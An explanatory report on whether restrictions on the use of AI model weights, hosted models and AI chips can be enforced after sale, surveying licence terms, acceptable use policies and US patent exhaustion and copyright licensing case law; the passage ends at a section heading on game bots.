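# Can restrictions on the uses of AI models and chips be enforced after sale?

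## What is sold, what is licensed and what the terms forbid

A use restriction is a term that limits what a buyer or licensee may do with a product. Both AI developers and the companies that make the chips their models run on write such terms. Meta bars military use of its Llama models, OpenAI bars customers from training rival models on ChatGPT's output, and Nvidia does not license the drivers for its consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. Customers encounter these terms when they buy, download or sign up. Any forbidden use happens later, often in private, and sometimes the person responsible never dealt with the seller. The seller's options for responding depend greatly on exactly what the customer received.

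### A chip, a file and a service

Chip makers usually sell their chips outright, often through distributors. The buyer owns the chip as a physical object and no longer has it after reselling it. But a graphics chip does very little without a driver, the program through which a computer operates it. Under Nvidia's driver licence agreement (the version of February 2025), Nvidia keeps ownership of the software and permits its use only with chips that Nvidia designed and sold. A person who buys an Nvidia graphics card therefore owns the card but has only a licence to use the driver.

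Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. They are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy practically for free. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, with or without restrictions on use. The term is looser than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of most open-weight models withhold the training code and data, and that Meta attaches restrictive conditions to Llama. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of open weights as quick and irreversible, and mentions thousands of text models that users have retrained to switch off their safeguards.

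A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and customers reach it through an app or an API (a programming interface). Customers send text and get text back but never hold a copy of the model, so the provider can cut off their access. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the use restrictions. Meta cannot cut off access to a Llama file on somebody's laptop.

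One person can use a model as a downloaded file while another uses the same model as a service. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, describes "managed inference providers", which run open-weight models on their own hardware for customers who would rather not do so themselves. The provider controls its copy of the model and can cut off a customer's access, but the model's developer may have no control over either.

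### Property rights, contracts and licences

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, generally for about twenty years. Copyright lets the creator of a work control its copying, adaptation and distribution. Both are property rights, so they bind everyone, including people who never signed a contract with the owner.

A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce, and it normally binds only the people who made them. Lawyers call the relation between those people privity. Outsiders are not bound because the duty comes from having agreed. This limit also protects second-hand buyers, who would have to research the history of every object if any seller could attach permanent private rules to it. Courts have mostly been wary of such restrictions, called servitudes on goods, which bind whoever holds the object.

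A sale transfers ownership and ends some of the seller's rights. Under US law, an authorised sale ends the patent holder's patent rights in the item (patent exhaustion), and the owner of a lawful copy of a copyrighted work may resell that copy without permission (first sale).

A licence is permission to do something that the right holder could otherwise forbid. A field-of-use licence, for instance, allows the use of an invention or work only for a stated purpose or market. The terms of a licence can be conditions or covenants. A user who breaks a condition is acting outside the permission, which can make the use an infringement. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it gives the licensor only a contract claim. Lawyers have real doubts about whether a developer holds copyright in its model weights. If it does not, a copyright licence to the weights permits only what people could do anyway,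 and any force the terms have must come from contract.

Suppose a student downloads Llama 4, clicks "I Accept" and passes the file to a friend, who builds it into a military drone. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it can probably pursue the friend directly, because he copied the file and used it without permission. If Meta has only a contract, it would naturally sue the student, since the friend can answer that he never promised anything. To counter that defence, Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) treats mere use of the model as acceptance and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. The second requirement is a light version of a flow-down clause, which makes a licensee impose the same restrictions on everyone it supplies.

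### What the terms forbid

The restrictions sort fairly well by purpose, though some companies use several kinds at once.

Developers usually list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, which they incorporate in their licence or terms of service. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with weapon development, malware, fraud and spam. Much of this is already criminal, and the policy gives Meta a private legal claim as well. But the policy also covers uses that break no general law, such as a defence ministry or the operator of a nuclear power station using a language model. For these uses, the policy may be the only restriction.

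Developers protect themselves with terms against competition, which today mainly target distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar customers from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Anthropic forbids business customers to access its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Both companies assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs. The customer therefore owns the text but still may not train a rival model on it, so the ban depends on the contract. Meta's Llama 4 licence allows people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

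Other terms restrict commercial use. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2026) lets anyone use its M2.7 model non-commercially, but "commercial use requires prior written authorization". Some licences restrict only large businesses. Meta requires a separate licence for Llama 4 from any company that had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before the model's release, so a company that passes the threshold later does not need one. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that the French developer Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2 withdraws a company's rights whenever its revenue for the preceding month exceeds $20 million. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence, which Willison (2026) quoted in July, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models, once they and their affiliates pass $20 million of revenue in any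 twelve months.

Other terms restrict where a product can be used. The licence rights for Meta's Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text "are not being granted to you" if you live in the European Union or your company has its main place of business there. Anthropic allows use only in supported regions, and OpenAI excludes territories under US embargo. Nvidia's driver software for GeForce and Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", though this doesn't restrict the cards themselves. The clause could equally be classed as a term about money, since Nvidia sells other chips for data centres.

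Meta words its military and European restrictions differently. In the military clause, the user agrees not to do certain things, which reads like a covenant, while the European clause withholds permission altogether. This difference matters later in the report, although a court would look past the phrasing to the whole agreement.

### How common the terms are

The fullest survey of acceptable use policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), is now dated. Klyman took a list of developers and looked for binding restrictions on use, first in each company's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any document that those two referred to. By April 2024, Klyman had found policies from 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main model. Klyman then coded 127 distinct restrictions in the policies.

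The lists had little in common. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, contained 6. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and only seven prohibited weapons-related content. On competition, six developers banned training on their models' outputs, another sixteen banned building a competing service, and eight had no explicit ban. More than 40 of the restrictions concerned content that may be illegal anyway. Policies also changed over time. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted its line on "military and warfare" in January 2024. The survey analysed only developers that had a policy, so it did not count those without one, whose number Klyman put in the tens.

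*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a better count for the present. It covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. It records each model's licence and whether its model card, the descriptive page that comes with it, refers to an acceptable use policy. Its figures divide the 500 as follows, with the remainder in the "other licence" row.

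| Terms attached to the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence (mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT) | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes a use policy | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other licence, partly restrictive | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

About one in five popular open-weight models (21.2%) came with a use policy, and three in five came under a licence that allows almost any use. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, are a borderline case. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website, but the models carry permissive licences and their model cards do not mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. In their view, the Apache licence grants such broad rights that it leaves no legal room for a separate use policy.

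*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weighted licences by downloads, which reflect use better than a count of models does, and found that models under an acceptable use policy accounted for 9.7% of downloads in 2025, down from 14.5% in 2023. Less popular models are less likely to declare any licence. More than a third of the items that *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined declared none.

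The January count is already slightly out of date. By 19 November 2026, Google's Gemma 4 was under Apache 2.0, according to the licence tags that *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) collected. Moonshot and MiniMax have meanwhile tightened their commercial terms. Some developers seem to be giving up on using licences to prevent harm while others are getting stricter about commercial use, though these releases are too few to establish a trend. One reason to leave out use restrictions, according to the Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), is that people who intend misuse may ignore them, so the burden falls on responsible users. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus tried a middle course. They released the weights under Apache 2.0 but required people to accept a use policy before downloading them (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

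### Four questions to ask of any term

A term restricting use is legally enforceable only if a patent, a copyright, a contract or a statutory duty supports it.

License terms bind the first customer most easily, but models on Hugging Face pass through many users. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes ethical constraints there as voluntary disclosures that have to be restated with each new generation of reuse.

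If a user breaches Meta's licence, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. Anthropic can cut off a customer's access. Damages may be hard to recover. On its face, the liability clause in Anthropic's commercial terms protects both sides, excluding lost profits and capping damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A customer who distilled Anthropic's model into a valuable rival might therefore owe no more than a year's fees, although Anthropic could still ask a court to order the customer to stop.

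A company that hosts its own model can look for breaches in the traffic on its machines, and Anthropic also requires customers to answer reasonable requests about how they use the service. Klyman notes that the developer of an open-weight model has few ways to monitor it when someone runs it locally or another company hosts it. The seller of a graphics card has much the same problem once the card is in a customer's server room, unless the card's driver reports back to the seller.

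## Patent rights after a sale

US courts no longer let a patent holder use its patent to restrict how people use a chip it has sold. If they did, a chip maker could print "no military use" on its product and sue any military user for patent infringement, without a contract with that user or a record of how the chip got there, because a patent binds people who never agreed to it. US courts have allowed something close to this at times, most recently between 1992 and 2017. When the patent holder has licensed another firm to make the chip, a limit on that firm can still be enforced under patent law.

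An authorised sale exhausts the patent rights only in the chip sold. Other chips of the same design remain under the patent until they are also sold with permission. In the leading modern case, *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, Chief Justice Roberts (2017) called exhaustion "uniform and automatic". It applies whatever restrictions the contract contains and wherever the sale takes place.

### Coffin lids, projectors and eyeglasses

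The Supreme Court took a long time to settle on such an absolute rule. *Adams v. Burke* (1873) was a dispute about territory. In 1865, two inventors with a patent on a coffin lid transferred their rights within ten miles of Boston to a firm called Lockhart & Seelye. They later transferred the remaining rights to Adams. Burke, an undertaker, used coffins that the firm had made and sold inside the ten-mile area for burials in Natick, about seventeen miles from Boston. Adams sued him and lost. The Court held that someone who lawfully buys a patented article inside the territory may use it anywhere, because the patent's owner has already received payment for it.

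Lockhart & Seelye had sold the coffins without any condition, so the Court did not have to decide what effect an express restriction on the buyer would have. In 1912 it approved a restriction that the A. B. Dick Company had placed on its mimeograph machines, an early kind of office copier. The machines were sold with a licence that required buyers to use only the company's own ink, paper and supplies. *Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling about computer chips, recounts that the 1912 Court accepted any reasonable and lawful condition, provided the buyer knew about it.

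That rule lasted five years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Motion Picture Patents Company v. Universal Film Manufacturing Company et al.* (1917). The plaintiff owned a patent on the mechanism that fed film evenly through a projector. It licensed a manufacturer to make and sell projectors, each with a plate attached. Under the plate's terms, a buyer could use the machine only with films that contained another patented invention and came from the patent owner's licensees. The buyer also had to follow further terms that the patent owner would set later, and anyone who removed the plate lost the right to use the machine. A New York theatre business bought one of these projectors and paid in full. It then leased its playhouse, including the projector, to the Prague Amusement Company, which showed two films from Universal. The patent owner sued Prague and two Universal companies for infringement,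 although none of them had made any agreement with it.

The Court ruled against the patent owner and overruled the mimeograph decision. It held that a patent covers only the invention described in its claims, which here was the feeding mechanism. The films were not part of that invention, and the patent statutes did not provide for notices like the one on the plate. The stakes were large because 40,000 of these machines were in use and no other mechanism worked successfully with film. The justices added that a special contract between the patent owner and a buyer fell outside patent law.

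A label on a chip closely resembles that plate. Still, a chip maker could have pointed to gaps in the ruling. Much of the reasoning concerned supplies used with the machine, whereas a ban on military use restricts how the machine itself is used. The Court also wrote that exhaustion follows "a single, unconditional sale", so lawyers could ask whether a conditional sale had the same effect.

*United States v. Univis Lens Co.* (1942) extended exhaustion to unfinished goods. Univis had patents on multifocal lenses. It licensed one company to make lens blanks, which are rough pieces of glass fused from segments, and licensed others to grind the blanks into lenses and sell them at prices Univis fixed. When the government brought an antitrust case, Univis cited its patents as a defence. The Court assumed that the patents covered the grinding. But it held that selling a blank exhausted the patents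 on the finished lens, because the blank already contained the essential features of the invention and was useless until somebody ground it into a patented lens. Chips are in much the same position, because they do nothing until somebody builds them into a computer.

By then the Court had struck down restrictions that fixed prices or tied supplies, but it had not directly ruled on a restriction on use that was otherwise lawful. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, considered one in *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992). Mallinckrodt sold hospitals a patented device that delivered a radioactive mist to patients' lungs for diagnosis, and marked it "Single Use Only". Some hospitals sent used devices to Medipart, which reconditioned and returned them. A trial court dismissed Mallinckrodt's patent claim, but the Federal Circuit revived it, holding that a buyer who ignored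 the restriction could be infringing the patent if the restriction was lawful and part of the sale. A clearly worded ban on military use would probably have met that test.

### A notice to buyers of Intel's chips

The next big case, *Quanta*, involved chips. Patent owners who license a component maker often want payment from its customers too, since the customers produce the more valuable finished goods, according to LESI's *The U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Patent Exhaustion*, an article from a society of licensing professionals written soon after the ruling. LG Electronics was apparently in that position. In 1999 it had bought a portfolio of computer patents, three of which dealt with keeping outdated data out of use, ordering memory requests correctly, and sharing a bus, the set of wires that connects a computer's components. LG licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used these inventions,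 but the licence gave no permission to third parties who combined Intel's chips with other companies' parts. A separate agreement required Intel to tell its customers so in writing.

Quanta and other computer makers received the notice, bought the chips and combined them with non-Intel memory and buses anyway. LG sued for infringement. The Federal Circuit ruled for LG on this point, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it.

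LG first argued that its patents included methods, and that nobody can sell a method. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, answered that a product can embody a method. Otherwise, he reasoned, patent lawyers could avoid exhaustion by describing a machine as a procedure. LG also argued that the chips were incomplete. Thomas compared them to the lens blanks, because the chips already contained everything inventive and had no reasonable use outside a computer that practised the patents. Quanta had only added standard parts according to Intel's specifications.

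The remaining question was whether LG had authorised the sales, since only an authorised sale exhausts a patent. LG said it had never authorised sales to customers who would use other companies' parts, but its licence let Intel sell to anyone. Intel's duty to send notices was in the separate agreement, and under its terms a breach would not affect the licence. Intel had sent the notices anyway. So LG lost partly because of how it had arranged the deal. It would have had a much better case if the licence had forbidden sales to customers who planned to use non-Intel parts and Intel had knowingly sold to them. Thomas expressly left open whether LG could have claimed damages for breach of contract, since LG had not tried to do so.

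The ruling also leaves chip makers a limited way to restrict use after a sale. Selling a device that uses one patented invention does not exhaust a patent on a different invention, unless the device substantially embodies that one too. Suppose a chip maker patents a way of linking ten thousand AI chips into a cluster, and the linking is the inventive part. A single chip has other uses, so selling it would probably not exhaust the cluster patent. The maker could then use the patent to object to some uses in data centres, but not to a drone with one chip in it. The patent-law site Patent Horizon advises patent owners to keep such combination and method patents out of a licence when a customer can use the product without them.

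Hungar, who had argued the case for the US government, concluded that the Court had accepted the government's view that the exception for conditional sales was invalid. The Federal Circuit disagreed and continued to apply *Mallinckrodt* until a dispute about printer ink reached the Supreme Court.

### Lexmark's single-use cartridges

Lexmark sold toner cartridges for laser printers. Customers could pay full price for a cartridge with no restrictions, or get about 20 percent off under the "Return Program" by signing a contract to use the cartridge only once and give the empty one to nobody but Lexmark. They owned the cartridge either way. Lexmark also put a microchip on each discounted cartridge to prevent reuse after the toner ran out.

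Other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the microchip, refilled the cartridges and sold them for less than new ones. These companies had signed no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark could not enforce its contracts against them. In 2010 Lexmark sued a number of them for patent infringement, and eventually only Impression Products remained as a defendant.

The Federal Circuit sided with Lexmark in 2016, with two judges dissenting. It started from the Patent Act, under which a person infringes by using or selling a patented article "without authority". In the court's view, exhaustion was a presumption that a buyer gets full authority to use and resell the article, unless the seller clearly withholds some of it. Impression Products knew about the restriction and agreed that it was lawful, so on this reasoning it had no authority to resell the cartridges. According to the law firm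 Finnegan, the majority reaffirmed *Mallinckrodt* for any restriction that was clearly communicated and otherwise lawful.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Roberts wrote that the Federal Circuit had started from the wrong premise. A buyer does not need the patent holder's authority to use a thing, because the right to use it comes with ownership. The patent only adds a power to exclude, and the sale ends that power, so the seller has no patent right left to withhold. The source of the buyer's right decides the case, because the seller could limit that right if it came from the seller's permission.

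Roberts also gave practical reasons. A garage that repairs and resells used cars can do business because it knows that the people who bring in cars own them. If the makers of thousands of parts kept their patent rights after the first sale, the garage would have to guard against hidden lawsuits. The problem is worse for complicated products. Roberts cited a brief from Intel and others estimating that a generic smartphone might involve 250,000 patents. His reasoning rests on a long hostility in English and American law to restrictions on resale, which he traced to the seventeenth-century jurist Edward Coke.

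The rule's drawback is that it applies regardless of what the parties wanted. Lexmark's customers chose the restriction in exchange for a discount, and Impression Products knew the terms. A seller who cannot enforce such a bargain against later holders may stop offering the discount. Roberts considered the parties' expectations irrelevant because contract law can handle the dealings between them, while patent rights also affect strangers. He acknowledged that Lexmark's restrictions might be valid as contract terms.

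### Sales abroad

Lexmark had also sued over cartridges that it had sold abroad and that Impression Products had imported into the United States. Since 2001, the Federal Circuit had held that a foreign sale leaves US patent rights intact. It reasoned that exhaustion is fair when the patent holder has received the price available in a market that US patents protect, and that a seller abroad has not received that price. The government proposed, as a compromise, that a foreign sale would exhaust the patent unless the seller expressly reserved its US rights.

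Roberts rejected both positions. He wrote that the Patent Act entitles the seller to one payment that it finds satisfactory, but not to any particular price. The Court had already held in 2013 that foreign sales exhaust US copyright in the copies sold, and many everyday products involve both patents and copyright. A foreign sale exhausts a US patent only if the US patent holder made or authorised the sale. In an 1890 case, a German manufacturer's sale of lamp burners did not exhaust the US patent because the Americans who held it had no involvement in the sale.

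In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the other justices about the cartridges sold in the United States and dissented only about those sold abroad. She argued that a US patent gives no protection in other countries, where a competitor could sell the same product without consequence under US patent law, so it made little sense for a foreign sale to use up US patent rights. She also thought the comparison with copyright was weak. The Patent Act lacks the Copyright Act's explicit first-sale provision, and patent laws vary a good deal from country to country, while the 174 countries that had joined the main copyright treaty give authors broadly similar protection.

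Her argument has some logical force, but no other justice joined her. A US chip maker that sells chips in Singapore therefore cannot use its US patents to stop someone from importing them into the United States, even if the invoice forbids it.

The rules differ between countries. In the European Union, only a sale within the European Economic Area exhausts the patent. British law traditionally treated a sale as giving the buyer implied permission to use the product. In *National Phonograph v. Menck* (1911), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London held that a patent owner's restriction can bind a later buyer who knew about it when buying. Australia's highest court abandoned that approach in 2020, in another case about refilled printer cartridges. In Britain, that approach may still apply to goods first sold outside Europe.

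### Limits on a licensed manufacturer

A patent holder can also license another company to make its product under a field-of-use licence, which limits that company to one market. Such limits are enforceable under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Elec. Co.* (1938), which concerned vacuum tube amplifiers.

The Transformer Company had a licence to make and sell the patented amplifiers for private and home use. It sold some to the General Talking Pictures Corporation for use in cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not cover such sales. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the amplifiers as if the seller had never had a licence, so both companies were infringing. The Court observed that licences limited to certain uses were an old practice whose legality nobody seemed to have questioned, and the parties had agreed that such licences were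 common.

The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court reasonably objected that the transaction was still a sale, whatever the two companies had in mind. Could the buyer's original intention alone have made it an infringer if it had changed its plans and never put the amplifiers in a cinema, or if they had been destroyed first?

The Federal Circuit later relied on this precedent in *Lexmark*. It reasoned that if a patent holder can use a licence to control what the licensee's customers do, a patent holder who sells directly should have the same control. Roberts replied that a licence does not give the patent holder control over those customers. In his reading, the Transformer Company lost because the patent holder had not authorised its sales, and an unauthorised sale does not exhaust patent rights. When a licensee keeps to its licence, its sale counts as if the patent holder had made it, and the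 patent can no longer be enforced against the buyer.

Roberts explained that sales and licences are treated differently because they transfer different things. A sale passes an object into commerce, where later buyers need to know that their title is clear, while a licence shares out the patent holder's power to exclude. A manufacturer needs permission to make somebody else's patented invention, so it has no grounds to complain if the permission is narrow. The buyer of a finished chip, however, has rights that come with owning it.

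A patent holder can therefore limit which sales its licensee makes, but not what people do after a permitted sale. Sometimes only a few words in the licence separate the two kinds of limit. Roberts imagined a company that licenses a manufacturer to sell computers for non-commercial use only. If the manufacturer complies by having every customer sign a promise not to use the computer in business, each sale exhausts the patent, and a customer who breaks the promise breaches a contract but does not infringe the patent. In *Chrimar v. Alcatel-Lucent*, by contrast, the licence restricted which customers the licensee could sell to. Finnegan reports that sales to anyone else were unauthorised and did not exhaust the patent.

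### A ban on military use

Suppose an American firm holds valid patents on an AI chip and wants to keep the chip out of weapons. A private company in Texas wants to use the chip in armed drones it builds for foreign customers. Whether anyone infringes the patents depends on how the firm distributes the chip.

| What happens | Who infringes the patent |
|---|---|
| The firm sells the chip with the ban on its label, and the drone company buys it | Nobody |
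| A manufacturer with a licence to sell only to civilian customers knowingly sells to the drone company, which also knows about the limit | The manufacturer and the drone company |
| The same manufacturer sells to a video game studio, which later resells the chip to the drone company | Nobody |
| The firm rents the chip out for civilian work, and the drone company rents one and builds it into a drone | The drone company |

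The firm cannot enforce its patent in the first and third rows. A label does not preserve patent rights, and a restricted licence protects the firm only until the first permitted sale. In the third row, that was the sale to the studio, a genuine civilian customer. The sale ended the firm's patent rights in the chip, so the drone company may use it even if it knows about the firm's policy.

The outcome in the second row depends on what the buyer knew. In *General Talking Pictures* the Court expressly declined to say what would happen to someone who bought the amplifiers in the ordinary course of trade. An unauthorised sale does not exhaust the patent, and a person can infringe a US patent without knowing that it exists, so an innocent buyer seems open to suit. But Roberts wrote that the patent holder in that case could sue the buyer only because the buyer had taken part in the licensee's infringement.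 A firm that wants to rely on a restricted licence would be wise to make the limit well known among likely buyers.

If the licence only requires the manufacturer to collect a signed statement of civilian use, a drone company that lies in that statement has probably still bought the chip in an authorised sale. The patent holder is in a stronger position if the licence withholds permission for any sale to a weapons maker, but the manufacturer then bears the risk of being deceived and may want a higher margin in return.

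The firm would find it harder to stop an army than the company in Texas. If the US government uses a patented invention without permission, a federal statute (section 1498 of title 28) lets the patent owner claim reasonable compensation from the government but not get an order to stop. The same applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its authorisation. A US patent does not cover what foreign armies do abroad, so to stop them the firm would need patents in those countries and courts there willing to enforce them against the state.

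### Renting the chip, or refusing to sell it

Renting works because exhaustion depends on the patent holder giving up title, which the firm in the fourth row never did. If the customer sells the rented chip, that sale is also unauthorised, and the firm can also demand the chip back. After *Lexmark*, Patent Horizon suggested that companies worried about imports could lease their products and require customers to pass them on only by a further lease, so that no sale took place.

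However, courts look at the substance of such arrangements. When patent owners have described the transfer of a product as a licence rather than a sale, courts have uniformly found the patent exhausted anyway, according to LESI. A "lease" with one payment at the start and no return date would probably exhaust the patent too. A genuine lease requires the firm to wait for its money, bear the risk that the chips lose value, and keep track of them. This is feasible for a few thousand expensive machines in known data centres, but much less so for graphics cards sold in shops.

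Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for mobile phones, refused to sell its chips to phone makers unless they first took a separate licence to its patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips". The policy was largely a response to exhaustion, because without it a phone maker could have bought the chips, declined the licence and argued that the purchase had used up Qualcomm's rights in the technology inside them. Qualcomm also refused to license rival chip makers, whose sales would have exhausted its patents in the same way.

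The Federal Trade Commission sued Qualcomm under antitrust law and won at trial. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals, and that the policy did not unlawfully harm competition in chips, partly because phone makers owed the same royalties whichever company's chips they used. The court did not hold that a separate licence preserves patent rights after a sale.

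Qualcomm's arrangement would enforce a use restriction less effectively than it secured royalties. An AI chip maker could refuse to ship chips until each customer signed a patent licence that allowed only civilian use, and customers who needed the chips badly would sign. But selling a chip would exhaust the patents embodied in it, so the maker could enforce only the customer's promise, and a company that bought the chip second-hand would have made no such promise. Demanding the licence also requires considerable market power, which tends to attract scrutiny from competition authorities.

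*Lexmark* still governs, and the Federal Circuit's most relevant recent decisions address peripheral questions about these arrangements. JD Supra's *Latest Federal Court Cases* (2026) describes a February ruling that upheld damages for the chemical company BASF against Ingevity, which had unlawfully tied one product to another. Ingevity argued that some of BASF's losses came from lawful enforcement, but the court held that the tying only had to be a material cause. A chip maker that uses patent licences to push customers towards its other products runs a similar risk.

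The other ruling is more encouraging for patent owners. Schwabe's *A.L.M. Holding Company. v. Zydex Industries Private Ltd* (2026) concerns two companies that jointly own six patents on asphalt. They had given another company an exclusive licence but kept royalties, a say over sublicences and shared control of lawsuits. In May the Federal Circuit held that this gave them enough of a stake to sue, according to Holdman's summary for a licensing society. A chip designer that keeps similar powers could therefore hand all production to one manufacturer, limit that manufacturer to civilian customers, and still bring lawsuits itself.

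### Weights, which people copy

Patent law treats copying a product very differently from using it, and the main authority is Bowman v. Monsanto, a case about patented soybeans. The distinction matters more for AI models than for chips, because anyone with a file of weights can copy it far more easily than a buyer can copy a chip.

Monsanto had patented soybean seeds that survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for only one season and not to save any of the harvest for replanting. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, followed these terms for his main crop. He wanted cheaper seed for his riskier late-season crop, so he bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, which sells them as food or animal feed. Most local farmers grew Monsanto's variety, so Bowman expected many of the beans to have the patented trait. He planted them, sprayed the field and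 saved seed from the plants that survived, and he did this for eight crops. Monsanto sued, and a court awarded it $84,456.

Bowman argued that the farmers' sales to the elevator had exhausted the patent. In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co. et al* (2013), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, agreed that he could eat the beans, resell them or feed them to animals. But he could not grow more of them, because exhaustion applies only to the particular article sold. If buyers could also make copies, she reasoned, the patent would be worth only a single sale. Bowman replied that planting is the normal use of a seed, and that the beans had copied themselves. Kagan rejected this "blame-the-bean defense" because Bowman had chosen, planted and tended the beans.

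A person who downloads an open-weight model seems to be in an even weaker position than Bowman, because they make a new copy on their own disk, with the developer's permission, instead of receiving an object from the developer. If a valid patent covers the model, that permission is closer to a licence to manufacture than to a sale, and *General Talking Pictures* suggests that the developer can limit it to certain fields. Someone who then used the copy in a weapon, outside the permitted fields, would be infringing. So would a friend who copied the file without permission, even if the friend had never seen the licence.

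Many developers give their models away, but the Federal Circuit held in *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013) that giving away a patented product exhausts the patent just as selling it does. That case, however, concerned blood glucose meters, physical objects that passed to new owners. The nearest equivalent for a model would be giving away hard drives that contain the weights. The owner of such a drive could use that copy or give the drive to someone else without infringing the patent.

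Even this owner would have to copy the weights into a computer's memory to run the model. Kagan left room for such cases by noting that copying might be "a necessary but incidental step" in using an item for another purpose. She pointed to a provision of copyright law that lets the owner of a program make the copies needed to run it. The Court did not decide whether patent law has a similar exception. It would be odd if it didn't, because nobody could then use the drive they own.

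All of this helps a developer only if it has a valid patent that covers the model, and such a patent is hard to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A developer would probably need to have invented something in the model's architecture or in the way it runs, and its patent would then cover that invention wherever it appeared. The trained weights themselves would be hard to patent. Some developers have also given up this option in advance, because many open-weight models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone a patent licence with no limit on the field of use.

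Patent exhaustion rarely arises with a hosted model, because the provider does not hand over a copy. A patent would give the provider little protection against distillation. A rival that trains its own model on the provider's outputs infringes only if that model, or the way the rival trains or runs it, uses the patented invention.

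## Copyright licences and the record of open-source enforcement

A chip maker cannot use patent law against someone who buys its chip second-hand. The owner of a program has a much better chance of enforcing conditions against later recipients under copyright law, because people copy a program whenever they pass it on, and copying needs the owner's permission. Suppose a programmer publishes a program and lets anyone copy it on condition that her name stays on it. One company removes the name and gives the program to a second company, which copies it into a product. The second company never made an agreement with her, but it still needs permission to copy her work. It can't rely on her licence without meeting the condition, and without the licence it has no permission. Not knowing about the condition is no defence, just as not knowing about a patent is no defence to infringing it.

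Open-source licences depend on this mechanism. They let anyone use, change and share a program and its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes the program to offer the source code too, and each new recipient gets permission directly from the original authors.

Copyright covers only a few acts, mainly copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing or displaying a work. Using a work for a bad purpose is not one of them, so a burglar who learns to pick locks from a library book has not infringed the author's copyright. Programs are a harder case because a computer has to load a program into memory to run it, and US courts have generally treated that as copying since a Ninth Circuit decision in 1993. Model weights are harder still because copyright may not protect them at all.

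### A condition on model-railway software

Robert Jacobsen, a physicist in California, led a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for controlling model trains. They published it under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. Matthew Katzer copied some of their files into a competing program that he sold. According to Stanford's centre for internet law (Stanford CIS, 2008), Katzer did not describe his changes or include the licence information, though the licence required both.

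Jacobsen sued for infringement and asked for an injunction. The trial court refused the injunction because it considered the licence "intentionally broad" and thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. A contract claim would have left Jacobsen with little, because it is hard to prove a financial loss on software that costs nothing. *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, by the law firm Brooks Pierce, explains that an infringement claim made an injunction easier to get and offered the prospect of legal fees and statutory damages. A court can award statutory damages without proof of loss, though generally only if the owner registered the copyright in time.

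The appeal in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* went to the Federal Circuit because the dispute also involved a patent. In 2008 the judges sided with Jacobsen, largely because of the licence's wording. Its stated purpose was to set out "the conditions under which a Package may be copied", and it granted the rights to copy, modify and distribute "provided that" the user met them. California contract law treats "provided that" as conditional language, according to the intellectual-property site Filewrapper. If the facts were as Jacobsen alleged, Katzer had therefore copied and distributed the files without permission. The judges also said that a free licence can protect something of economic value, since people who release work under one can gain a reputation and get improvements from others.

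The trial court refused the injunction a second time in 2009, for lack of evidence of harm. The parties settled the following year, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction.

### A covenant against game bots

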